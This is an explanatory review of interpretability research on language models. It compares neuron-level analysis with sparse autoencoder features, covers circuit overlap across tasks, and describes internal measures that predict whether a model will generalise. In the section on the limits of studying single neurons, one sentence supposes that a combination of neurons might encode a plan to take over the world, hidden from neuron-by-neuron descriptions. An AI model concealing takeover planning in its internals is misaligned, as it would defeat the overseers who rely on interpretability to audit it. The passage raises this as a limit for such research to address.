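### What a neuron contributes

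Most attempts to interpret a neuron start with the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to a model's output.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It pushes the model towards the word "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but it promotes the same word in both cases. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

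Shone and Dunlap sampled occasions on which a neuron contributed something, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. Cammarata's 2% to 4% measures something different, the share of poles that he can't yet explain. Some neurons could still contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next, because such cases wouldn't count towards Shone and Dunlap's 1%.

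Shone and Dunlap also tested an objection based on earlier findings that the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer. If so, a neuron's vector might mean "Texas" at layer 10 and something else at layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore compare the outputs of early and late neurons without a separate translation for each layer, which makes neuron pathways easier to follow.

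The two facts share the "John" neuron only at the last step, where the model outputs a name. Knowing about the Gospel doesn't help answer questions about password crackers. A shared neuron is better evidence of generalisation if it represents something both questions depend on, as the Texas features do for questions about Dallas and Houston.

### How facts are spread over neurons

Another objection to studying neurons is that a model seems to store each fact across many of them. Shone and Dunlap confirm this, finding that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it. Shone and Dunlap describe the recall as following several interpretable paths, much like the two routes to "Austin" in the Dallas graph.

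An invented example shows why such facts are hard to remove. Suppose a model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, and the raw score for "John" is 6 points higher than that of its nearest rival. Twelve neurons contribute 0.5 each to this lead. Some represent the Bible, others authorship or the name itself. Ablating any three leaves a lead of 4.5, so "John" is still about 90 times as probable as its rival. An experimenter who ablated the neurons one at a time would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

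Storing facts in this way could allow a model to generalise. Neurons for the Bible or for authorship can contribute to many facts, so together they may make a sensible answer more likely for a question that was not in the training data. They may also make a wrong answer more likely if it has the right associations. In this respect, the neuron view resembles the bag-of-heuristics view.

Understanding individual neurons doesn't guarantee that researchers understand the whole model, however. Nanda worries that they may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to show that they haven't missed anything. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with one for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Describing each neuron separately wouldn't reveal such a combination. Tigges and colleagues' modes are a step towards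 finding one, because they include the neurons on either side.

### When a small change selects different features

The case for neurons also depends on how reliable the alternative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is. A common type, the TopK SAE, gives every feature a score, keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) examined what happens to features close to the cutoff.

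If an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and four features score 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, it selects the first two. If an intervention in an earlier layer then lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, the third feature replaces the second. The third feature's value jumps from 0 to 3.0 and the second's drops from 3.0 to 0, although each score changed by only 0.1. Li calls a feature's distance from the cutoff its margin. An ordinary attribution graph ignores margins and keeps the original selection, so it would predict a change of −0.1 in the second feature and none in the third.

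This was the usual result when Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on consecutive layers of very small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in feature values.

Li then built a "margin graph", which adds the predicted change to every feature's score and selects the top k again. The error measure is

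error = ‖predicted change − true change‖ / ‖true change‖

so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is what one gets by predicting no change. On the main pair of SAEs, the median error fell from 0.739 for the ordinary graph to 0.121 for the margin graph.

The margin graph predicted the model's behaviour less accurately than the ordinary graph, even though it was otherwise the better graph. Li inserted each graph's predicted feature values into the model and measured how well they predicted the change in its preference for the right verb form, such as "is" rather than "are". The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all.

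The SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out, explains this result. When two features swap places, the SAE's reconstruction changes a lot but the activation hardly changes, so the error must change in the opposite direction and cancel most of the difference. Li's test kept the old error, so nothing cancelled it. Many of the features that switch on or off after an intervention therefore reflect changes in the SAE's description rather than in the model. Neuron activations don't have this problem because they are part of the model's own computation.

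These results don't apply to all learned features. On two SAEs that keep every positive score, so that features fade in from zero instead of jumping, the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075. The JumpReLU transcoders behind the Haiku graphs do have a threshold at which features jump, but Li didn't measure any JumpReLU SAEs. The size of the intervention also matters. When Li reduced a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19% to 25% of cases, and both graphs were nearly exact. The experiments on Haiku used much stronger interventions.

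Predictions over longer chains were inaccurate. When Li predicted the effect of a change two layers later by converting it into features at the layer in between, the ordinary graph had an error of 0.884. Calculating the same effect through the residual stream, without that conversion, gave an error of 0.053. This adds to the doubts about long pathways, since each conversion loses whatever the features fail to capture.

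### Different training runs, different features

A trained model has one fixed set of neurons, but SAEs trained on it from different random starting values produce different lists of features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for general readers, gives this as one reason for the disappointment with feature maps in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model reported different results, and features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God", for example, might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection to religion.

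To measure how much SAE features differ between runs, Li trained several SAE pairs on the same layers of Pythia-70M and tried to rewrite the attribution graph from one run in terms of another's features. Matching each feature to at most one counterpart reproduced only 22% of the graph, while allowing each feature to correspond to a combination of several reproduced 57%. Only about a fifth of the feature directions had a single matching direction in the other run.

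The cutoff caused much of the remaining disagreement. Combinations of all the second run's features reproduced 85% of the graph for the features that the first run had selected. This fell to 47% when Li allowed only the features that the second run had selected. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Even two runs with the same starting values lost nearly as much if they saw the training data in a different order.

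The two runs therefore capture much of the same information but divide it differently. This is a serious problem for claims that two prompts share a particular feature, because the feature may not exist in another SAE trained on the same model. Claims about groups of features should be more robust. The antonym circuits in Haiku also matched better as groups than as individual features.

### The case for keeping learned features

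Some things a model represents may have no neuron of their own. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image model, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The paper reports that the neurons gave a less complete account of the network and were harder for people to interpret. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result may partly reflect the design problems that Cammarata describes. Still, it shows that neurons aren't automatically the best units for describing a network.

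In language models, the main difficulty for this view is the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 192 times as many neurons as its residual stream has dimensions. Unless most neurons represent the same concepts as other neurons, the stream must hold more concepts than it has dimensions, even if each neuron represents only one. Attention heads take this mixture of concepts as input. Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream to explain why a head attends to a position, and a list of MLP neurons doesn't offer an equally direct way to explain this.

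Learned directions also have an advantage when researchers know what they are looking for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Attempts to use SAE features for tasks such as lie detection have also generally failed to beat simpler methods.

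Finally, features can make an explanation much shorter. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder described each token in Haiku with about 235 active features, whereas keeping the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions nearly intact takes about 286,000 neurons per token. The comparison favours the transcoder, which misses part of what the MLPs compute and belongs to a different model. But a person can read through 235 features, while anyone working with hundreds of thousands of neurons will have to group them, which again raises the question of which ones belong together.

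## Does overlap between two tasks show a shared method?

The evidence for shared features in Haiku included an addition feature active in both plain sums and journal citations. Other researchers have looked for reuse on a larger scale by finding a circuit for each of two tasks and measuring how much the circuits overlap. They often take a high overlap as a sign that the model uses the same method for both. However, a model may need some of its parts to process any text, and those parts would appear in both circuits even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

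### Early evidence of reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. In the name task, the prompt describes Matthew and Robert being at a school and Robert giving a ring to someone, and the model has to name Matthew. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, "inhibition" heads steer later heads away from it, and "mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the colour task, the prompt lists three coloured objects, and the model has to give the colour of one. Some heads again detect a repeated word, in this case the object, and mover heads copy the answer. The heads between these two steps direct the mover heads towards the right word, rather than away from the wrong one as in the name task.

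Twenty-five of the 32 most important heads (78%) belonged to both circuits. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active on these questions but spread their attention over all the colours. They then forced these heads to attend only to the wrong colours, and did the same with one other head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

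That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Better evidence is that the mover heads, which they had not altered, then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for the name task. The heads therefore affect one another in similar ways in both tasks, which overlap alone can't show. Not every pair of circuits overlaps. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit for comparing years shared essentially no heads with the one for names.

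Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more closely related tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 Small, the three circuits shared several important heads, including one that links neighbouring members of a sequence only if they are in order. The researchers found similar heads in Llama-2-7B. When they ablated the heads for any one of the three sequences in that model, it failed on 98% to 100% of two-digit additions, compared with 33% when they ablated random heads.

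Lan and colleagues conclude that addition and sequence continuation share circuits, but their comparison with random heads is a weak control. Removing heads that the model needs for almost every task would also have ruined its addition. A fairer control would be to remove heads that matter just as much for an unrelated task.

### Overlap and function can come apart

A more direct way to compare two tasks' circuits is to keep one circuit, ablate the rest of the model and test what remains on the other task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) did this in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols, and found a circuit of neuron-level activations for each operation.

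Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. That may not be far above chance for the larger circuits. The largest contained 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.24. The circuits for three operations (reversing, swapping and moving the first symbol to the end) overlapped more with one another, at 0.36 to 0.42, but they did worse on one another's tasks than the circuits in several pairs that overlapped less.

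Success on another task can also be misleading. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model on swapping, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different results. It was still copying, which gives the correct symbol at most positions in a swap. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it could repeat just the last symbol, but the union of the two did so with 78% accuracy. This suggests that parts of a model can combine to do new tasks, at least in a small model trained only on such operations.

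Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared method either. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language with five that involve abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. In five language models, even the circuits for the form tasks overlapped little with one another. Yet these circuits performed better on other form tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly reports that six instruction-following tasks shared an overall organisation but few of their most important heads and neurons.

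### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026) object in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the earlier studies of reuse couldn't distinguish a shared method from parts that every task needs. They compared six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They used five open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

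For each prompt, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the units that they kept on at least half of its prompts. They ran the analysis once with components as the units and once with MLP neurons, and measured two properties. Consistency is how far a model relies on the same units from prompt to prompt:

consistency = (units in the task's circuit) / (units kept on one prompt)

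Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 239,616 neurons, so one prompt's circuit contains about 24,000. The average task circuit contains 2,242 neurons, which gives a consistency of about 9%. Across all models and tasks, the median consistency was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

Specificity is how much more a task depends on its own circuit than on the circuits of other tasks:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost by ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit)

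Li and Subramani calculated the gap with two kinds of ablation, setting units to zero or to their average activation. They also repeated the analysis with a second attribution method called relevance patching (RelP), which changes some of the rules for calculating gradients. The table gives the average gap in percentage points:

| Units | Attribution method | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
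| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Performance on a task fell almost as much when the researchers ablated another task's components as when they ablated that task's own. For neurons, the harm depended heavily on which task's circuit they removed. Neuron circuits for different tasks also had almost no overlap, except for the two sets of science questions. So neither components nor neurons gave circuits that were both stable within a task and specific to it.

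The low consistency of neurons is compatible with a model using related methods for different sums. Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is relevant to only 2 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If a unit must matter on half of all prompts to be included in a task circuit, the circuit will leave out this feature and every other rule that narrow. The narrow-rules view therefore predicts low consistency. The attribution scores could also easily miss units that recognise sums in general, because the comparison prompt for addition was another sum in the same format.

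### Why shared parts may be general machinery

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. In one Gemma model, the circuits for logic and for names were identical. Yet a model is unlikely to evaluate "true and (false or true)" the same way it works out who received a ring.

A simpler explanation is the size of the units. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of its components has 24. In the two Gemma models, well over 90% of the components in these circuits were MLP layers. Two circuits of that size made up only of MLP layers would share at least 22 of the 26, an overlap of about 0.85, whatever the tasks were. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same layer but use different neurons in it.

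The same fact limits what the small specificity gap can show. A model without most of its MLP layers will probably fail at nearly everything. If accuracy falls to chance whichever circuit the researchers remove, the gap is close to zero even if the layers do different work in each task. The 0.7-point gap is good evidence that these circuits don't isolate a task, but it provides little evidence about whether two tasks share a method.

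Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where all six circuits shared 17 components. Six random circuits of this size would almost never share even one. Fourteen of the 17 were MLP layers. The researchers suggest that these layers do work that every task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge or turning tokens into a useful representation, but they didn't examine the layers individually.

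The other three components were attention heads. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which often means the head is idle. Another sent an average of 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. In three of the tasks, a large share went to the words relevant to the task, such as 34% to the digits in sums and 47% to the names in the name task. The third split its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did. A head that finds the relevant words is useful in many tasks, so two tasks can share one even if the model then does different things with those words.

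Further evidence comes from ten saved copies of OLMo-2-1B from different stages of its training. Under a stricter threshold, which required a component to be in the circuit on at least 95% of prompts, consistency was highest very early in training, at 44% to 67%, and then declined. At that early stage, the model's accuracy on addition, science questions and colour questions was still near chance, so the high consistency can't have reflected a working method for those tasks.

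These findings weaken Merullo and colleagues' result less than Lan and colleagues'. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads when they found the 78% overlap, so MLP layers can't explain it, and they tested what the shared heads do in their experiment on the colour task. Still, both of their tasks involve finding a repeated word and copying another word from the prompt, so the tasks may share these operations and little else.

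A shared answer format can also produce overlap between tasks that the model solves by different methods. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language use some of the same attention heads. Since both tasks require a yes or no, the comparison can't show whether the overlap comes from how the model weighs evidence or how it produces the answer. The three multiple-choice tasks in Li and Subramani's study have the same problem.

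### Addition and learned features

To see whether some components were specialised, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts that belonged to only one task. Ablating the shared part caused the largest loss on every task except addition. For most tasks, ablating the parts exclusive to that task's circuit harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself, so those parts were no more specialised than the shared part.

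Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on sums, but only 25% on the other tasks. Models may have dedicated parts for arithmetic. The result may also reflect a difference between the six tasks, because addition is the only one whose answer isn't a name or label from the prompt, or "true" or "false". Comparing addition with another task that requires a new answer, such as naming a capital, would help to decide between these explanations.

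One might expect SAE features to be both consistent and specific, because each should stand for one concept wherever it occurs. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B and found that features behaved much like neurons:

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Average consistency | Specificity gap (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
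| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Much of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. An SAE with four times as many features per layer gave about the same consistency on two of the three tasks tested and slightly lower consistency on addition. One clear advantage of the feature circuits was that they had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits but were similarly important and specific.

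The higher figure for addition is some evidence that models use shared features, but it doesn't show that these features do the adding. They might represent the format of the prompt, as the recurring features apparently did in the name task. Ablating those features left accuracy at 100%, while ablating the top features for each individual prompt made the correct name much less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. The SAEs also left up to 53% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained, and the experiment didn't ablate that part, so it could contain some of the shared computation.

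### When the attribution method matters more than the task

If circuits describe how a model does a task, two methods for finding them should give similar results. But for the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A researcher who compared two addition circuits, one from each method, could easily conclude that they belonged to different tasks, less similar than addition and science questions.

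At the component level, EAP-IG tends to select parts of the model in earlier layers, while RelP tends to select parts in later ones. RelP also finds less overlap between tasks, and its component circuits seem to matter less. On a measure that compares the damage from ablating a circuit with that from ablating a matched random set, EAP-IG components scored 0.56 on average and RelP components 0.11. For neurons the two methods were about equal, at 0.49 and 0.50.

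An overlap figure from a single method therefore partly reflects that method. The finding that components were less specific than neurons is more robust, because it held under both methods and both kinds of ablation. It remains uncertain for larger models and longer tasks, because no model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters and no task involved several steps or free writing.

### Reuse as a way of generalising

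Li and Subramani also reply to their own criticism. Circuits' lack of specificity is a failure only if tasks should have separate circuits. Training might instead favour parts that work in many situations, such as an operation that finds a relevant item earlier in the text and links it to the current question. A model could then handle an unfamiliar task by applying this operation to new content, and the shared parts would largely explain why it generalises.

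Some shared heads seem to be specific to a type of task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, 73% of the "lexical task heads" it identifies for a task were the same for both kinds of prompt. Similar tasks, such as retrieving different kinds of facts, had many of these heads in common, while unrelated tasks such as translation often used others. Heads needed for every text wouldn't vary with the task in this way.

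But two tasks can use the same heads in different ways. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a small network are directly connected. Under one instruction, the models had to say whether a path leads from A through B to C, and under another, whether A connects directly to C. The facts and the answer format stayed the same, so only the task could explain a change inside the model. In all five models they studied, changing the instruction changed the same heads' influence on later parts of the model. In the smallest model, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled.

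They then ran a more controlled test in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. The prompt asked about the first fact, but the researchers added a vector in an early layer that made the models answer as if it had asked about the second. The same later heads now responded more to changes in the second fact, although the prompt had not changed. The effect of one head's output on another also changed, by varying amounts. In Gemma, a description fitted to the current task predicted a later head's response with 53.6% less error than an average over both tasks. In Qwen, the error was only 5.0% lower.

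These results are a reason not to treat a shared head as proof of a shared calculation. They are also compatible with the reply, because looking up whichever fact the question asks for could be one general operation whose target changes.

### An experiment that could separate the readings

Ablation can't distinguish a shared method from general machinery, because removing either would harm both tasks. A better test would transfer information between tasks. A researcher could choose two tasks that share a step but not a format, such as a plain sum and a citation whose year requires addition. For comparison, they would also choose two tasks with the same format but no common step, such as a sum and a question about which of two numbers is larger. They would then find the units that each pair shares and copy those units' activations from one task to the other, using different numbers in the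 two prompts.

If the shared units carry out addition, copying them into the citation should produce a specific wrong year that the researcher can predict. If they serve a more general purpose, copying them should have no effect or cause errors without that pattern. The copied units must represent only part of the result, such as its last digit, because late units may carry the finished answer. Copying those would change the output even if the two tasks reached their answers by unrelated methods.

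Lindsey and colleagues' feature swap on the *Polymer* citation comes close to this design, because it changed only the last digit of the predicted year, to the digit that the new feature represents. Researchers who wanted to extend this from one feature to the overlap between whole circuits would have to choose the tasks before looking for shared units, and include the pair that shares only a format.

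## Does sharing predict where a model will succeed?

If a model uses one method for two versions of a task, it should do best on the second version when it uses the same units as for the first. Researchers can test this by checking whether sharing is higher where the model succeeds than where it fails, even if they don't know what the shared units do. To be useful in practice, a measure of sharing should also improve predictions based on the model's confidence in its answer, the simplest predictor of success.

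### The same sums in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 open models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in each of four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

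The researchers used attribution patching to find each model's circuit for sums in digits. They paired every prompt x with an altered prompt x′ in which plus and minus signs trade places, so 44 + 22 becomes 44 − 22. If A is the model's own answer to x and B its own answer to x′, its preference for A on any prompt z is

m(z) = log P(A | z) − log P(B | z)

They rescaled this preference to equal 1 on x and 0 on x′, then estimated how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributes to it. Using the model's own answers matters because the models were mostly wrong in the word formats. A score based on the right answers would have picked out neurons that could produce those answers, rather than the ones the model was using.

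The digit circuit consists of the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on sums in digits. An item's loading is the sum of these neurons' scores on that item:

loading = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

where each s is the score of one neuron in the digit circuit. A loading of 0.6 means that, by this estimate, restoring the digit circuit's activations would recover 60% of the model's preference for its original answer.

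The researchers also found a circuit for each word format and measured its overlap with the digit circuit. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 for two random sets of this size. This means that the digit circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the English circuit, and about one in seven or eight with the Spanish and Italian circuits. The models are more accurate in the formats with more overlap.

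Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. Training data could explain much of this, since a model trained on more Spanish may both represent Spanish number words more like digits and get more Spanish sums right. Thirteen models from six families are too few to separate such causes.

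### Failure is easier to predict than success

The results for individual items are more informative because they compare sums within one model and one format. Correct items had a higher average loading than incorrect ones in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

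The model almost always fails when the loading is low. A high loading makes success more likely, but the model still often gets the sum wrong. For instance, it might use the right neurons but misread one of the number words. A low loading is less useful for predicting failure in Italian than in English. At the median Italian accuracy of 6.8%, predicting failure on every item would be right 93% of the time, whereas the typical model gets over a third of the sums right in English.

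Because attribution scores are approximations, De Varda and colleagues also copied the digit circuit's activations from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how much of the preference this restored. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, models again tended to get an item right when copying restored more of the preference. Random neurons from the same layers predicted correctness much less well.

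Random units are a weak control here, as they were in Lan and colleagues' study. But Li and Subramani's neuron circuits for different tasks rarely overlapped, so machinery used for many tasks is less of a concern than in studies of whole components.

Two further checks used only Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, a digit circuit found from sums that the model got wrong did not predict its accuracy on sums written in words. In the second, the researchers chose items so that accuracy was 80% in every format, and the circuit from any format predicted success in all the others. The digit circuit is therefore special only in being the easiest to find, because models get most sums in digits right.

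These checks don't rule out difficulty as the cause of the correlation. The sums have two or three terms of two or three digits each, and half require a carry. Easier sums might have a higher loading and also be answered correctly more often, even if the loading doesn't affect the answer. The copying experiment has the same problem because it compares the same easy and hard items. Researchers could test this by comparing sums of equal difficulty, or by strengthening the digit circuit on failed items and checking whether the answers improve.

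It is also unclear what the shared neurons do. All of them are at the last position, where a model both completes the calculation and chooses the first token of its answer. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of why their measure works and haven't linked the circuits to any algorithm. A high loading could reflect a single method for addition or many narrow rules that respond to numbers in either format. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, heuristic neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer on calculations that the model got wrong.

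### Loading compared with confidence

A model's output already contains a simple measure of uncertainty. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

It is close to zero when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. De Varda and colleagues calculated it just before the first token of the answer and compared it with loading in Llama-3.1-8B. Their regression also included the average log-probability of the model's answer and two probes trained to predict correctness on sums in digits. The table gives the share of the variation in correctness that the regression attributes to each of the two main predictors:

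| Format | Loading on the digit circuit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy did about as well as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages. It also takes less computation, because it requires only one run of the model, whereas loading requires a second prompt, the model's answers to both prompts and a backward pass. Loading can therefore flag a doubtful answer only after the model has given it.

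Loading remained a significant predictor in all three languages after the researchers accounted for the other measures, so it contains some information that entropy lacks. It also did at least as well as the probes, which had learned from 2,000 sums labelled right or wrong, even though loading needs no labels. Loading could therefore help where nobody has an answer key, but the comparison covers only one model.

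### Checking for a step the model should take

A more specific approach is to find an intermediate result that a model computes when it answers correctly, then check whether the model also computes it on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others. A simple method computes two intermediate results, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes only if both are true. Llama got 96% of these questions right with dollar signs but 91% with lira signs, although the currency makes no difference to the comparison.

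The researchers first had to find where the model represents each intermediate result. They took pairs of dollar questions that it had answered correctly and exchanged part of its internal vector between them. If P picks out the part of a vector that lies along a chosen set of directions, the new vector is

h = h(first) − P h(first) + P h(second)

Training adjusted the directions until the exchange changed the answers as the simple method predicts. The best locations were in layers 8 to 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

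Their main method, counterfactual simulation, inserts this part of the vector from a lira question into many dollar questions. Suppose the lira question asks whether 12 is between 10 and 15, so the price is below the upper bound. One of the dollar questions asks whether $9 is between $3 and $7. The correct answer is no, because $9 is above the upper bound. Inserting the lira question's "below the upper bound" result should change the answer to yes. If the model gives the expected answer to nine out of ten dollar questions, the lira question scores 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the result in its usual form, so its answer to the lira question is more likely to be wrong.

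Value probing is an alternative that takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on dollar questions to predict the intermediate result from the same part of the vector, then apply it to the lira question. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to its most likely value. If it assigns 97% to "below the upper bound", the model has probably made the comparison in the usual way, whereas 55% means the vector lies near the boundary between the two values. In this task, researchers can compute the score before the model writes anything, so they can use it to forecast an error.

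The researchers compared methods by their AUC on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the lira questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 and value probing 0.777. The best confidence measure scored 0.631, and a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.627. That probe had scored 0.955 on dollar questions, which shows that a classifier can rely on signals that disappear when the format changes.

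### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on four other tasks. The model had to identify the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and follow an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task they made two changes that should not affect the method, such as adding typing errors, translating names or rephrasing the question. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten altered settings, and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines.

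Its advantage over confidence grew with the size of the change. In the city task, the prompt gives two examples before the question. The researchers took both examples from a single country and then asked about a city elsewhere. The table shows four of these countries, with the best of four confidence measures in each case:

| Country of both examples | Model's accuracy | AUC of confidence | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
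|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With ordinary examples, the model's accuracy was 90%. After two examples about cities in Suriname, however, it may confidently repeat "Suriname" for a third city that is elsewhere. The error would not show in the model's confidence, but checking whether it had looked up the right country could still reveal it.

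Confidence remained a better predictor than counterfactual simulation in some settings. It scored 0.931 against 0.860 when the passages in the Harry Potter task were longer than usual, and 0.810 against 0.785 on the unaltered multiple-choice questions. These questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the only common mechanism the researchers could use was the choice between lettered options.

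The form of the answer probably explains part of the difference from de Varda and colleagues' results. A model answers a sum with a number straight away, so the entropy before the first token reflects its uncertainty about the answer. In the price task, the model may write several sentences, and their probabilities also reflect its choice of wording. Huang and colleagues also found that confidence predicts success best when the possible answers are tightly constrained.

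Counterfactual simulation also requires someone to know how the task should be done. In the price task, anyone who knows this can compute the answer directly, so the high score is evidence about generalisation but doesn't solve a practical problem. The method would be more useful on tasks where people know one necessary step but not the whole answer.

A step that affects a model's answer may not predict whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers strongly influenced the output but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. They suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not its final answer is right.

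### Circuit stability

The methods described so far compare a new input with a circuit or step found on familiar inputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) instead compares circuits across parts of a single task. A model with one general method for addition should use much the same circuit for two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

Sun uses soft circuits, which give every connection between components a score instead of including some and leaving out the rest. The score of a connection e is

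c(e) = average of (error with e ablated − error of the intact model)

Sun estimates these scores with EAP-IG. To compare two parts of a task, he ranks the connections in each part by score and calculates the correlation K between the two rankings. A model's circuit stability is the average of K over pairs of parts. If the task can be divided in several ways, he uses the lowest average.

The first case study covers addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the sums into 64 groups by the length of each number, from one to eight digits. Groups whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or higher formed roughly five families, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums with a longer first number. Swapping the two numbers often moved a sum into another family, and in some cases changed accuracy by more than 20%. If the model used the rule that order doesn't matter, it should have done equally well both ways.

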